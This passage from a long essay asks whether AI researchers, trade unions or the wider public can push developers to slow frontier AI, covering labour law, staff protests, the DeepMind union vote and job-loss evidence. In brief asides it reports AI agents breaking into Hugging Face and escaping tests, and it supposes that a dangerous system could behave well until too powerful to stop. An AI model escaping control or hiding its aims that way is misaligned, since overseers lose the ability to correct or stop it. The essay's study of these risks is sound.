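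Employers may also lawfully hire permanent replacements for workers in a protected strike over pay or conditions, though the strikers keep a claim to later vacancies. The law is weakly enforced even where it is clear. Andrias writes that American employers can delay recognising a union for years and face almost no penalty for illegally firing its organisers.

Alexander's plan has two further legal weaknesses. The Act does not protect supervisors, and a senior researcher who assigns work to a team may count as one, so the people a company most needs may have the least protection. Unions can also lose their exemption from competition law when they combine with employers, as the Supreme Court held in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965). Two workforces that agreed to refuse the same work would be fairly safe legally if their purpose was to protect their own jobs or conditions, but not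 if Altman and Amodei had quietly asked them to do it. Alexander acknowledges that his looped-transformer example may be borderline legal, and says that human-level AI might arrive before a court case is decided.

### Protests over military use

Staff protests have so far mostly concerned military contracts. In 2018 Google employees campaigned against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. They circulated an open letter and questioned executives at company meetings, and Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Andrias treats this as proof that employees can change what their company builds. But the programme continued. Palantir took over the contract, according to Lovely, and militaries have reportedly used Maven to choose targets in the Iran war.

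Google was less willing to give in after that. In 2024 employees protested against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide computing services to the Israeli government. Google fired 28 of them according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026), or 50 according to Lovely.

Early in 2026, nearly 1,000 Google employees and more than 100 at OpenAI signed a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They opposed the Pentagon's use of their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. In April more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified military work. Google and OpenAI signed Pentagon agreements anyway. By May, Anthropic was the only leading AI company that had refused, according to Fortune (2026).

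Google's agreement excludes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control", according to BBC reporting cited in *Google DeepMind Engineers Quit Over Military AI* (Dennis, 2026). These are some of the restrictions that employees wanted, but staff cannot enforce them, and an official who wants to use the models for surveillance can argue about what "appropriate" means.

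Some DeepMind staff in London then turned to a union. In May, 98 percent of the Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind who voted backed a request for recognition, which would let the union bargain for the whole office. That figure probably overstates support across the office, because people who join a union usually want one, and most of DeepMind's 1,000 or more London employees may not have belonged to it. Google refused to recognise the union voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, the British conciliation service. If talks fail, the union can ask an official body, the Central Arbitration Committee, to require recognition, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026).

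The bargaining unit has since grown to about 1,200 people, who were still waiting to vote on 1 December. The union needs more yes votes than no votes, and its organisers hope that over half the office will take part.

The union's supporters want Google to stop supplying AI to the Israeli and American militaries, and to restore the promise it dropped in 2025 not to build weapons or surveillance tools. They also want an independent ethics body and a right to refuse work on moral grounds, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026).

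Winning the vote would not force Google to negotiate about most of this. Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, which the two unions have used to gather support, asks for bargaining over pay, hours and holidays. DeepMind's management now argues that bargaining must be limited to those subjects. The right to refuse work may be the union's best chance of winning more than that, because management could add it to employment contracts without promising to cancel anything. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) suggests that a union could still embarrass Google but might also lead the company to invest less in Britain.

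### Protests over loss of control

A military can do terrible things with an AI system that works as its operators intend, whereas loss of control means the system does what nobody intended. The two problems overlap when a weapon chooses its own targets, but none of the DeepMind union's demands would slow the development of more capable models, except perhaps an ethics body with the power to stop a training run. The union's published demands don't specify whether it would have that power.

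The largest staff appeal about loss of control is "Pacing the Frontier", a July letter to the US government from more than 1,200 employees. Some executives also signed it, and Amodei's September essay has nearly the same title.

The July letter asked the US government to act, whereas the letters about weapons asked Google to give up a contract, so their different results do not show that appeals about loss of control succeed where appeals about weapons fail. An executive can sign a letter to the government without stopping anything. The signatories would have faced a harder test if they had demanded that OpenAI and Anthropic pause by a certain date and said what they would do if the companies refused. The US government has so far responded with a voluntary accord.

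One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that people in the United States seem to worry more about extinction than about war contracts, and that this might be enough to start unions there. Alexander would start with the researchers' own jobs. If AI systems learn to build their successors, they will put AI researchers out of work, so even staff who think talk of extinction is silly might support limits on research into such systems. He may be right about how to recruit them, but a company could satisfy people who joined to protect their jobs by guaranteeing their salaries for five years, and then continue the research.

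### Shares, salaries and founders

Companies have bought off this kind of opposition before. When Google acquired DeepMind in 2014, it promised to keep the technology away from militaries and to set up an independent ethics board, which met once. In 2017 DeepMind's founders, worried about what Google would do with their inventions, tried to break away. Lovely reports that Google raised the salaries and share awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed.

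Staff showed their power most clearly in November 2023, in a dispute that had little to do with safety. OpenAI's board, which had a duty to humanity rather than to investors, dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back, and he returned within a week. The staff won because the company would have been worth very little without them. Many were about to sell shares at a high price, and some were loyal to Altman. How much each motive mattered is unknown, but both could work against a strike for safety.

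Loyalty may be an even bigger obstacle at Anthropic. A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that Anthropic's staff were more "Dario-pilled", meaning devoted to Amodei and his mission. This is a rival's opinion, and the same employee said that some people at Anthropic were interested in organising. Staff who joined because they trust a founder may see no need to organise against him, and may be the last to object if he later decides to race.

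Well-paid technical workers rarely join unions. Steinhorn cites official figures showing that only 3.7 percent of Americans in computing and mathematical jobs belong to one. Bailey reports in *Rockstar devs reportedly feared their GTA 6 bonuses would be at risk* that in November more than 75 percent of staff at the British arms of the games company Rockstar voted against a union, partly because they feared for their bonuses. Andrias is more hopeful, arguing that many engineers chose their work because they thought it would benefit society. They therefore feel betrayed when their employer uses it for something else, and this can move them to act when pay would not.

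Firing some researchers can discourage others from speaking up. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, accusing them of leaking information about experiments with looped transformers. Alexander writes that the accusations now seem to be false and that the company probably wanted to make an example of someone. If he is right, safety researchers at OpenAI have reason to keep quiet even when they haven't leaked anything. A union could have demanded to see the company's evidence.

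### When AI does the research

Researchers may soon lose their bargaining power because they are building systems meant to do their jobs. Alexander thinks this could begin in 2027. Lovely makes the same point in his title, and adds that everyone else would lose their leverage after the researchers do.

The companies' own figures suggest the change is under way. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. In September it estimated that Claude was leading 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Also in September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

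These figures should be treated with some caution. Anthropic used its own models to judge how much work Claude was leading, and people still supervised that work. Over half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In an independent trial, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions from two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as showing little or no improvement.

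How much a strike would hurt an AI company depends on how fast the company could continue without its researchers, and the share of work that AI does is a poor measure of that. If Claude writes 80 percent of the code but people still have to choose the experiments and notice when a result is wrong, a strike may stop nearly all progress. The strikers might even become more powerful for a while, because if AI doubles the pace of research, the company loses twice as much progress in each week that they hold it up.

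Researchers' power would fall sharply once AI could also choose the experiments and check the results. They would find it hard to see this coming, because the company would know better than they did how well it could manage without them. Staff who expect to be replaceable in two years therefore have a reason to secure safeguards now that will outlast their leverage. They would need a law, or at least an outside evaluator with a fixed term and a right to publish, because later management could renegotiate a contract.

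### Resigning or staying

A researcher who distrusts her employer can act without her colleagues. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September before his shares vested, warning that AI could kill everyone. Liguori and another researcher, Andreas Kirsch, resigned from DeepMind over military AI. Liguori was ashamed of the company's growing work with the American and Israeli militaries, and Kirsch thought Google's oversight was too weak for classified use.

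People who favour resignation argue that a safety researcher who stays helps to build the dangerous system and lends the company her reputation. Her presence may also reassure colleagues and recruits. If she gives something up to leave, outsiders have good evidence that she means what she says. Dennis reports that Cameron Chell, who runs a drone company, told Military.com that Google's staff can afford their principles because of the salaries they earn from AI. That objection is weaker against someone who gives up unvested shares.

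People who favour staying reply that the company will replace her with someone who worries less. She also loses her access to inside information and her vote in any union. The economist Albert Hirschman described in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) how the members who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave when it declines, which deprives the organisation of the people most likely to complain. Liguori had been part of the union drive at DeepMind, so the drive lost a supporter in the office when she left. But her departure also embarrassed the company into reconsidering its lifelong ban on criticism, and employees told Steinhorn that the publicity may have made management more cautious with the union.

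Whether staff should leave or stay depends on the person. Someone doing routine engineering that others can do will probably slow the company very little by leaving, and may do more good by staying as one of several hundred union members. A famous scientist can draw attention to a danger and delay the company's work by resigning. Many people who decide to stay will find it easy to keep putting off their objections. They could guard against this by writing down in advance what would make them leave, and telling a colleague.

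Employees can also threaten to resign unless the company makes a specific change, an option that Alexander says people often overlook. The threat works better if several people make it together.

Whistleblowers can give outsiders the evidence while still in their jobs, but they often do not keep them for long. Some companies check how often each employee has opened a leaked document, because they expect a worried person to read it repeatedly. An employee who complains internally and later leaks the same concern is also easy to identify. California's Senate Bill 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to a manager, but it does not cover someone who sends documents to a newspaper. A leak is less useful to the public than an inspection, because the whistleblower chooses what to reveal and the company can say the material is out of context.

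### Scientists outside the companies

Independent scientists can speak more freely, and many own no shares that would fall in value if AI slowed down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives governments an account of the evidence that didn't come from a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI. A minister who wants to require outside evaluation can cite its finding that most risk management is still voluntary. In September, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame, more than 20 researchers wrote in a joint paper that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. If that is right, waiting until 2029 for an enforceable duty to stop could be too late.

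Professors can't stop a training run by refusing to work, because the companies don't depend on their labour. A government can also accept everything in a scientific report and still do nothing.

Some people inside the safety field worry about how it has tried to make up for this lack of power. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argued in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking". It raises a great deal of money and places its members in governments and AI companies. Ngo thought other people would resist its members, as people usually resist a small group that is gaining power, even though he did not think they were especially selfish. He wanted the community to put more effort into earning public trust.

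The criticism recalls Gouldner's doubts about experts who think they should govern. Being right about the danger doesn't give a safety researcher or a developer a mandate. A union deals with part of this problem, because its members elect their leaders and can leave. If the DeepMind union wins its vote, it will be able to speak for about 1,200 people in London, nearly all of them well-paid employees of the same company.

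## The case for organised labour and the working class

The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, represents nearly 15 million workers, more than 10,000 times as many as the DeepMind union hopes to represent. Many of them do jobs that AI companies want to automate. If they came to see frontier AI as a threat to themselves, they could put far more pressure on developers and governments than a few thousand researchers.

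### Why unions look promising

Liz Shuler, the federation's president, told Semafor's Mueller in June 2026 that labour was "the only organized force left in the country" able to restore the balance between workers and technology companies. Unions have fewer members than churches, but they can strike. In 2024 dockworkers closed ports along the American East and Gulf Coasts for three days in a dispute partly about automation, as Ben Carroll, a labour organiser, recalls in Jacobin (2026). Unions also have paid staff and a steady income from dues, so they can keep a campaign going after news coverage fades.

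Their supporters also claim a broad interest. Most adults live on wages, their own or a relative's, and AI could hurt even people whose own jobs are safe. If an insurance company replaces its claims staff, some of them may retrain as electricians, and the extra competition will hold down electricians' pay. Shuler warned of the danger to workers in an April speech, which Broadband Breakfast reported in *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026).

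Unions do better than developers on authorisation, but only about one in ten American employees belongs to one, so most wage-earners have no say in choosing union leaders.

### An argument from unrest

Sterri and Skjelbred argue in *Automation and Its Discontents* that anger over lost jobs could lead to an international ban on frontier AI research. The University of Oslo paper appeared in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, and its argument has six main steps.

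1. Humanity may need a long-lasting ban on research into advanced AI in order to survive. Sterri and Skjelbred take this from three other philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne.
2. Governments will adopt and enforce a ban only under sustained public pressure, and people won't apply that pressure until they can see AI doing harm.
3. Accidents are an unreliable source of pressure. A company can describe a small accident as a fixable fault, and a large one may come too late. A dangerous system might also behave well until it is too powerful to stop.
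4. AI will probably replace many workers quickly, or lead them to expect it. Retraining takes time, and people may not bother if they think AI will take the next job as well.
5. Labour movements can turn the resulting anger into a demand for a ban, and can do this in many countries at once. Small business owners who fear ruin may join them.
6. Under enough pressure, governments will freeze AI at a level where it can't take more jobs. This would also protect people from more dangerous systems.

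A bookkeeper who has never heard of loss of control could support such a ban to keep her job. This is the argument's main attraction, because most people worry about their income more often than about extinction.

Sterri and Skjelbred think the shock has to be fast. If AI replaces people gradually, some will find other work, governments will calm the rest with small concessions, and many workers will blame themselves for not learning new skills. They write that "workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion", so campaigners might have to favour faster automation for a while and oppose policies that soften it, such as job protections, taxes on AI and a universal basic income.

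They admit that this is ethically dubious, but point out in its defence that society normally lets firms replace workers with machines, largely because automation benefits almost everyone in the long run. That defence is weak here because the plan is to stop AI once enough people have suffered. The workers who lost their jobs would be harmed by automation and miss much of the later benefit.

The plan would also lack authorisation, because someone who quietly opposes help for the unemployed to make them angrier can hardly claim to represent them. Sterri and Skjelbred expect that some safety campaigners would have to speed up automation while others befriended the unions. They worry that the strategy, which they have now published, would defeat itself if the public found out about it.

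Labour could mobilise against AI even if nobody deliberately worsened unemployment, so the rest of the argument should be considered separately. The fifth step is doubtful because China permits only one union federation, which the Communist Party controls. American workers might frighten Congress into considering a ban, but Congress would hesitate to stop American companies while Chinese ones continued. As Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge, mass unemployment could also bring an authoritarian government to power rather than lead to a treaty.

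Another objection is that dangerous AI may arrive before mass unemployment does. Proponents reply that investors will stop funding AI companies that don't sell profitable products along the way, so they expect automation to come first. But investors can be patient. They put tens of billions of dollars into Anthropic's listing when AI had displaced relatively few people, and by then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

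### What has happened to jobs so far

The best-known evidence of displacement is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. It used payroll records to compare jobs that AI can largely do, such as customer service and programming, with jobs that it can't. It found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 13 percent in relative terms since late 2022, while older workers in the same jobs had done much better. Jacobin attributes the same figure to the Dallas Federal Reserve. By August 2026, in the economists' latest update, employment in the young, exposed group was 19 percent below that of its peers.

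Some of the fall may have other causes. Higher interest rates also reduced hiring at technology companies after 2022, though the economists tried to allow for this by comparing workers within the same firm. The title of their update begins *No Widespread Displacement*. The losses they found are large but fall on a small part of the workforce.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found even less in Denmark. The study linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbots had made no significant difference to either, and the study ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent. The data ended in 2024, before companies had agents that could work alone for hours, so the study is better evidence about chatbots than about what employers can buy now.

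Forecasts of job losses from AI differ widely. Shuler cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could displace about 7 percent of American workers within ten years. Senate HELP Committee Minority Staff's *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers* (2025) puts the number of jobs at risk over the same period at nearly 100 million. The staff got this figure by asking ChatGPT to judge which tasks in federal job descriptions a machine could do, so the estimate deserves little weight.

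Even the Goldman Sachs figure might not produce the shock that Sterri and Skjelbred rely on. Seven percent of American workers is about 11 million people, or 1.1 million a year over ten years. American employers already lay off or dismiss more people than that in an ordinary month. At that pace, people who lost jobs to AI would be hard to tell apart from everyone else who lost one.

The Stanford pattern is also a poor basis for a strike. A 23-year-old who can't find a job has no employer to strike against and no colleagues to organise with, and she may well decide she chose the wrong degree. Fear of losing a job could mobilise many more people than have lost one, but employers and governments can calm that fear with promises.

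### The case for workers' control

Marxists have a different reason for turning to labour. Workers Vanguard's *Labor Must Lead Fight Against AI Bosses* (2026), published in October by a small American Trotskyist group, blames AI's harms on the people who own it. It argues that employers under capitalism use AI to dismiss as many people as possible and get more work out of the rest, whereas a society run by workers would use it to shorten the working day and remove drudgery.

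The newspaper says nobody in power will slow AI development, because American companies are racing one another and the American government is racing China. It sees the chief executives' calls for a slowdown as an attempt to get regulation that shields large companies from new and foreign competitors, and notes that they also asked for tighter export restrictions on Chinese companies. In this view, talk of extinction impresses the public and suggests that only the experts can be trusted with such a powerful machine.

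The newspaper therefore looks to the people who build and run data centres. Because the United States depends on AI for its economic and military position, these workers have a lot of leverage. They could use it to win control of the technology for workers and local communities, and to organise the American South, where unions are weak.

This account only partly explains the chief executives' behaviour. Jacob Coxon gave up unvested shares when he left Anthropic, which he didn't need to do to make the company sound impressive. More importantly, a company can profit from a true warning. Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) makes this point with the fable of the boy who cried wolf, in which there was a wolf. The article is a response to writers on the left who dismiss the danger as "criti-hype", criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the people selling it.

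The larger problem is that workers' control changes who gives an AI system its orders, but not whether the system follows them. A workers' government would have less reason to hurry for profit, but it would still want new medicines and shorter hours, and it might have a hostile neighbour. The Marxist argument supports workers' claim to decide what AI is for, but it gives them no special reason to build it slowly.

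### Cohen's features applied to AI

Few scholars have examined AI through class. Ericson, Dobbe and Lindgren, in *Tracing Class and Capitalism in Critical AI Research*, analysed 300 academic articles critical of AI and found that words about class appear mostly in one subfield, whereas race and gender come up across the whole field. As a start, the table applies the features Cohen attributes to the old working class to four groups whose work AI has changed. The last two rows concern the three safety demands.

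| | Office workers | Data labellers | Construction workers | People already displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | No, though numerous | No | No | No |
| Producers | Yes, partly of AI itself | Yes, of AI itself | Yes, of data centres | Not any more |
| Exploited | Yes, on Marx's account | Yes, often severely | Yes, on Marx's account | Not any more |
| In need | Mostly not | Often | Mostly not | Often |
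| Nothing to lose | No | No | No | Nearly |
| Able to act | For now | Barely | Yes | By voting |
| Willing to act | Some | Unclear | Mostly not | Unclear |

Wage-earners are a majority, but they disagree about AI because it affects them differently. For example, a moratorium on data centres might protect an accountant's job but put an electrician who builds them out of work.

An unusually broad group of people can claim to be *producers* of AI. UE, a union of electrical and machine workers, says in *AI for Public Good, Not Private Profit* that AI came from the labour of scientists and engineers and from data that working people generated. That is a good moral argument for sharing the profits, but it gives most of these producers no power. Striking miners can cut off the
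supply of coal, but journalists who strike can't take back a model already trained on their old articles.

Data labellers have a stronger claim, because developers still need them. They sort images, rate a model's answers or write examples for it to learn from, often through contractors in poorer countries. Kebreau (2024) complains in *AI workers must be organized* that people who compare data to oil forget the workers. The conditions can be terrible. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that Kenyans who labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI took home less than $2 an hour.

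Data labellers are the group most like Marx's proletariat because they are productive, badly exploited and often poor. But they have something to lose, since a halt to frontier training would end much of their work. They are also easy to replace, because a contractor can move the work from Nairobi to Manila. In 2023 more than 150 workers in Nairobi who labelled data or moderated content for American companies voted to form a union. The union may win them better pay, but it would need members in many more countries to delay a training run.

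People who have already lost their jobs to AI have the least to lose, but they have no work to withhold. Construction workers can delay a project for months by stopping work, but they generally want it to go ahead.

### Strikes by workers whom AI can replace

Like AI researchers, other workers will lose bargaining power as AI becomes able to do their jobs, because a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. Suppose a strike would cost an insurance company $1 million a day if nobody could do the strikers' work, and that this cost falls in proportion to the share of the work AI can do. The strike would cost $800,000 a day when AI can do a fifth of the work and $100,000 a day when it can do nine tenths.

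The demand also becomes more expensive to grant. A promise not to replace staff costs the company little while AI is bad at their jobs and a lot once it is good at them. So the union's threat weakens while the company's reason to refuse gets stronger. (As with AI researchers, the threat lasts longer if everything else depends on the part that AI can't do.)

This is a serious problem for Sterri and Skjelbred, whose strategy depends on waiting for widespread displacement. By the time workers are angry enough to demand a ban, many of them will have lost the ability to strike for it. They will still be able to vote, and a large bloc of angry voters can achieve a great deal. But retired and self-employed people can vote too, and unions attracted attention as candidates because their members could also strike.

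Carroll responds in Jacobin by looking for workers whom the industry will need for longer. Data centres need electricity, and three companies supply more than 75 percent of the world's gas turbines. Their main American plants, all in the Carolinas and Georgia, employ about 4,500 people in total. Turbines take more than a year to deliver, and one of the companies, GE Vernova, has orders booked into 2030. A long strike at these plants could therefore delay new data centres across the country. The factories that make large power transformers are concentrated in much the same region.

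The idea is good in theory because a shortage of power would slow frontier AI directly, whereas a strike by accountants would not. But a turbine strike would leave existing data centres running, and developers short of turbines already use batteries and converted jet engines. Carroll coordinates a group that encourages activists to take jobs in important industries, but its effort in power equipment has barely begun.

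Electricians and plumbers may keep their leverage for many years, since a robot that can wire a building seems harder to make than software that can process a claim. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) argues that public opposition to AI puts construction unions in a good position to make demands about safety and jobs. Developers facing local opposition need allies, so unions can gain leverage by withholding their support.

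So far these unions have mostly asked for work. They have negotiated labour agreements on large projects, including an OpenAI campus in Michigan, according to Fortune (2026). Such agreements usually forbid strikes until the project is finished, so the workers best able to stop a data centre may have agreed not to strike while it is being built.

### What unions have asked for

The AFL-CIO has concentrated on how employers use AI. In its 2026 survey of more than 1,200 workers, 95 percent wanted a person to make decisions about hiring, firing and pay, and 94 percent wanted to know if AI was monitoring them. Only 7 percent said their employer had told them about such monitoring, Broadband Breakfast reported. The federation's "workers-first AI agenda" would limit surveillance, prevent discrimination by algorithms and give workers a say before employers bring in AI.

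These are reasonable demands, and some are urgent. Shuler described a worker who felt ill and died after an AI system told them to keep working or lose their job. But none of the demands would require an outside evaluation, stop a training run or slow development, so a company could meet them all and still build a system that nobody can control.

Unions disagree most over data centres. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause construction until the federal government has safeguards in place. National Nurses United, the American Association of University Professors and the Association of Flight Attendants support it, according to Truthout's *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*. Shuler agreed when Mueller suggested that the AFL-CIO would not support a moratorium. She wants communities to have a say and data centres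 to pay their share, but she wants union members to build them.

The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers has asked its 900,000 members to lobby against any moratorium. Its political coordinator, Don Slaiman, rejects the common view that the jobs are temporary. He told Hsu, in *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI*, that the union has contracts running years ahead and that its members will keep upgrading the equipment. *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) reports that by October the electricians and plumbers had formed a partnership with OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone to fight moratoriums.

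Construction union members have a lot at stake in data centres. An apprentice in Columbus, Ohio, said that data centres made up 60 percent of her local branch's work, in Labor Notes' *On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise* (2026). But the organiser Stephen Lerner urges unions to join the opposition to data centres, in an essay that appeared on Portside as *It’s Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026). He would have to explain what work members like the apprentice could do instead.

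Other unions want to keep particular jobs. The Teamsters want a human "safety operator" in every driverless taxi and lorry. Shawn Fain, who leads the United Auto Workers, wants a 32-hour week, which some AI enthusiasts also think possible (Axios, *Unions bash AI as opposition grows*, 2026).

Two union leaders have gone much further towards the three safety demands. In September Melissa Donnelly, secretary of the Australian Council of Trade Unions, called for AI models to require a licence, with regular safety audits and compulsory reporting of serious incidents. Donnelly (2026) wrote in *AI tech pioneers' fears of AI beyond human control* that a regulator could ban an unsafe model from the Australian market. The proposal covers outside evaluation and gives the evaluators' findings some force, although Australia could not stop a company from training a model in California.

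The other is Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers. In May she was "not calling for a total ban on AI", according to an AFT press release. On 20 September, in AFT's *AI safety must be the priority* (2026), she called on officials to make safety as important as innovation. She wrote that warnings of rogue agents extinguishing humanity were "no longer the stuff of science fiction", as quoted in VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*.

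By December, Weingarten (2026), in *We Must Keep Humans in Control*, wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement and an immediate pause on frontier systems that could cause a catastrophe, until there were enforceable and independently verified safeguards. She therefore supports a version of the first two safety demands. She does not ask for an international agreement, but she rejects competition between countries as an excuse for inaction.

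Neither leader waited for mass unemployment. Donnelly cited the Hugging Face breach and AI researchers' resignations, and Weingarten cited warnings from inside the companies. This counts against Sterri and Skjelbred's third step, because an accident that did little lasting damage seems to have moved these leaders further than fear of job losses had.

It isn't clear how many of Weingarten's members agree with her. In a long resolution adopted in July, *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, her union, the AFT, demanded bargaining rights over AI at work, a right to refuse unsafe or untested systems, and a "tech tax" on AI profits, but not a pause on frontier development. Weingarten called for a pause in her own name, and members who dislike that can vote against her.

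Some members of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) already complain that its president, Randi Weingarten, decides too much without them. In 2025 the union accepted $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic for an academy that trains teachers to use AI. In MORE Caucus' *An Open Letter to AFT President Randi Weingarten* (2025), two New York branch leaders wrote that ordinary members had little say in the launch.

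In September the union signed a privacy agreement in which Microsoft promised not to train its models on pupils' or teachers' data except for narrow security purposes. The terms are legally enforceable, according to Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI*. Critics further to the left saw the agreement as a sell-out, and the World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) objected that Microsoft was also paying for the academy. The money is a conflict of interest, but three months later Weingarten still demanded a pause that would hurt all three donors.

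### A generous settlement on jobs

Protecting jobs and preventing loss of control are different aims. A salary guarantee could resolve most workers' concerns about their jobs, as it could for AI researchers, without reducing the risk of losing control of AI. Suppose Congress guaranteed every displaced worker 90 percent of their old salary for life. Most unions would regard this as a historic victory, and a large part of the movement against frontier AI might stop campaigning, but AI agents would be just as likely to escape from their tests as before.

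American car workers once accepted a smaller version of this deal. In the first half of the twentieth century, they fought for a say over technology and production. According to Truthout's *The Fight Against Big Tech’s AI Takeover Must Continue Past the Midterms*, their union's leader, Walter Reuther, then agreed to press less for control over new machines in return for regular pay rises, benefits and pensions. For many members it was a good bargain, at least for a generation.

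Several current proposals could have the same result. Truthout's labour sources suggest a four-day week, a universal basic income and "AI dividends", and the teachers' tech tax would help pay for schools and pensions. A retired teacher whose pension depended on taxes from AI profits would have reason to want those profits to grow. She might then oppose a long halt to development, even if she had supported the tax because she distrusted the companies.

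Supporters of labour reply that workers need power over the pace of development either way, because they can rely on a settlement only as far as they can enforce it. If a company promises its clerks an income for life and then replaces them all, they can't strike if it later stops paying. A law would be safer than a company's promise, but by then the company might be rich enough to get the law changed. Even a worker who cares only about money should therefore want to limit how fast AI makes her unnecessary. Like the researchers, she should act while employers still need her.

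Jacobin suggests combining labour power with state regulation in a "pincer movement". The state could write a rule that covers every developer, and unions could make abandoning it risky for politicians. Hsu reports that National Nurses United has persuaded some hospitals to negotiate over AI but could not stop them from using it. A law would give the nurses firmer rules to enforce.

The reply is right that both aims require power, but they often require power over different things. Workers who lose their jobs to AI mostly lose them when an employer starts to use it, whereas OpenAI's agents escaped before any employer had bought them. The Teamsters could, for example, win a rule requiring a human driver in every lorry in America without delaying the training of any AI model. Sterri and Skjelbred similarly warn that a ban on using AI would probably not affect research on more powerful systems.

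Protecting jobs and making AI safe overlap most on recursive self-improvement, since limits on it would also protect researchers' jobs, as Scott Alexander noted. A limit on new data centres would similarly slow both the automation of office work and the training of larger models. But relatively few union members work in AI research, and electricians have strong reason to oppose a limit on data centres.

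## The case for everyone exposed to the danger

No government could pay people to accept being killed by AI, though it could pay workers to accept losing their jobs to it. An AI system that nobody can stop might harm the owner of a data centre, the electrician who wired it and a farmer who has never heard of it, so all three have an interest in preventing that harm. Some writers conclude that everyone, as a group, has the best claim to demand safety. This group needs nobody's permission to speak for itself, but billions of people would have to act together, which they rarely do.

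### The bomb as a human issue

Socialists argued about this in 1980, when the danger was nuclear war and NATO had just decided to station American cruise missiles in Western Europe. The historian E. P. Thompson responded with *Notes on Exterminism, the Last Stage of Civilization* (1980). Although he was best known for a history of the English working class, he called the arms race "a human issue" rather than a class issue.

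Thompson used the word "exterminism" for the features of a society that push it towards killing multitudes, whether or not anyone intends it. Weapons laboratories need projects, arms workers need jobs, and governments find an enemy useful for silencing critics at home. Each side's new missile gives the other side a reason to build one. He noted that Britain spent £1,000 million on the Chevaline programme partly to give its weapons scientists something to do.

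Thompson thought the arms race, unlike imperialism, created no exploited group with a reason to fight it, because two equal powers were threatening each other. With no equivalent of Marx's proletariat, resistance had to come from people who had little in common besides the danger, including churches, trade unionists, ecologists and dissidents in Eastern Europe. He insisted on having people from both blocs, because governments could dismiss a peace movement in only one of them as the enemy's ally. American campaigners for slower AI are likewise accused of helping China, where citizens can't easily start a campaign of their own.

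Several Marxists disagreed. Harman (1980) defended the view that the bomb was a class issue. Davis (1982), in *Nuclear Imperialism and Extended Deterrence*, blamed the new Cold War on the economic crisis of the 1970s and the upheaval it had caused in poorer capitalist countries. The most useful reply for thinking about AI came from the critic Raymond Williams, who himself supported disarmament.

Williams pointed out in *The Politics of Nuclear Disarmament* that governments had deliberately sought and paid for nuclear weapons, for purposes they understood. Everyone could die in a nuclear war, but only a few people had ordered the missiles. Similarly, a few companies decide to train frontier models. Even if everyone shares the danger, a campaign has to work out who is causing it and what would make them stop.

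Williams also complained that campaigners kept returning to the horrors of nuclear war when they needed to settle what to ask for. Defenders of the arms race agreed about the horrors and used them to argue for deterrence. Britain had at least three disarmament campaigns, which sought to give up British weapons, to free Europe of nuclear weapons, and to disarm through the United Nations. The Labour Party's 1980 conference passed motions based on all three, which allowed politicians to be vague about which they supported.

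AI campaigners could easily make the same mistake. Several chief executives already agree that AI might kill everyone, and some treat this as a reason to build it themselves. A crowd that fears loss of control may also include people who want only outside evaluation.

Thompson was right that a human issue could attract people whom class politics had missed. According to Bromley and Rosenberg's *After Exterminism*, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) grew from a little over 4,000 members in 1979 to about 250,000 by 1983, counting local groups. Two-thirds of its national members belonged to no union, and 74 percent belonged to no political party. Its autumn demonstrations grew from 60,000 people to 400,000. But the first cruise missiles still arrived in Britain in November 1983.

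### Fear as a bond

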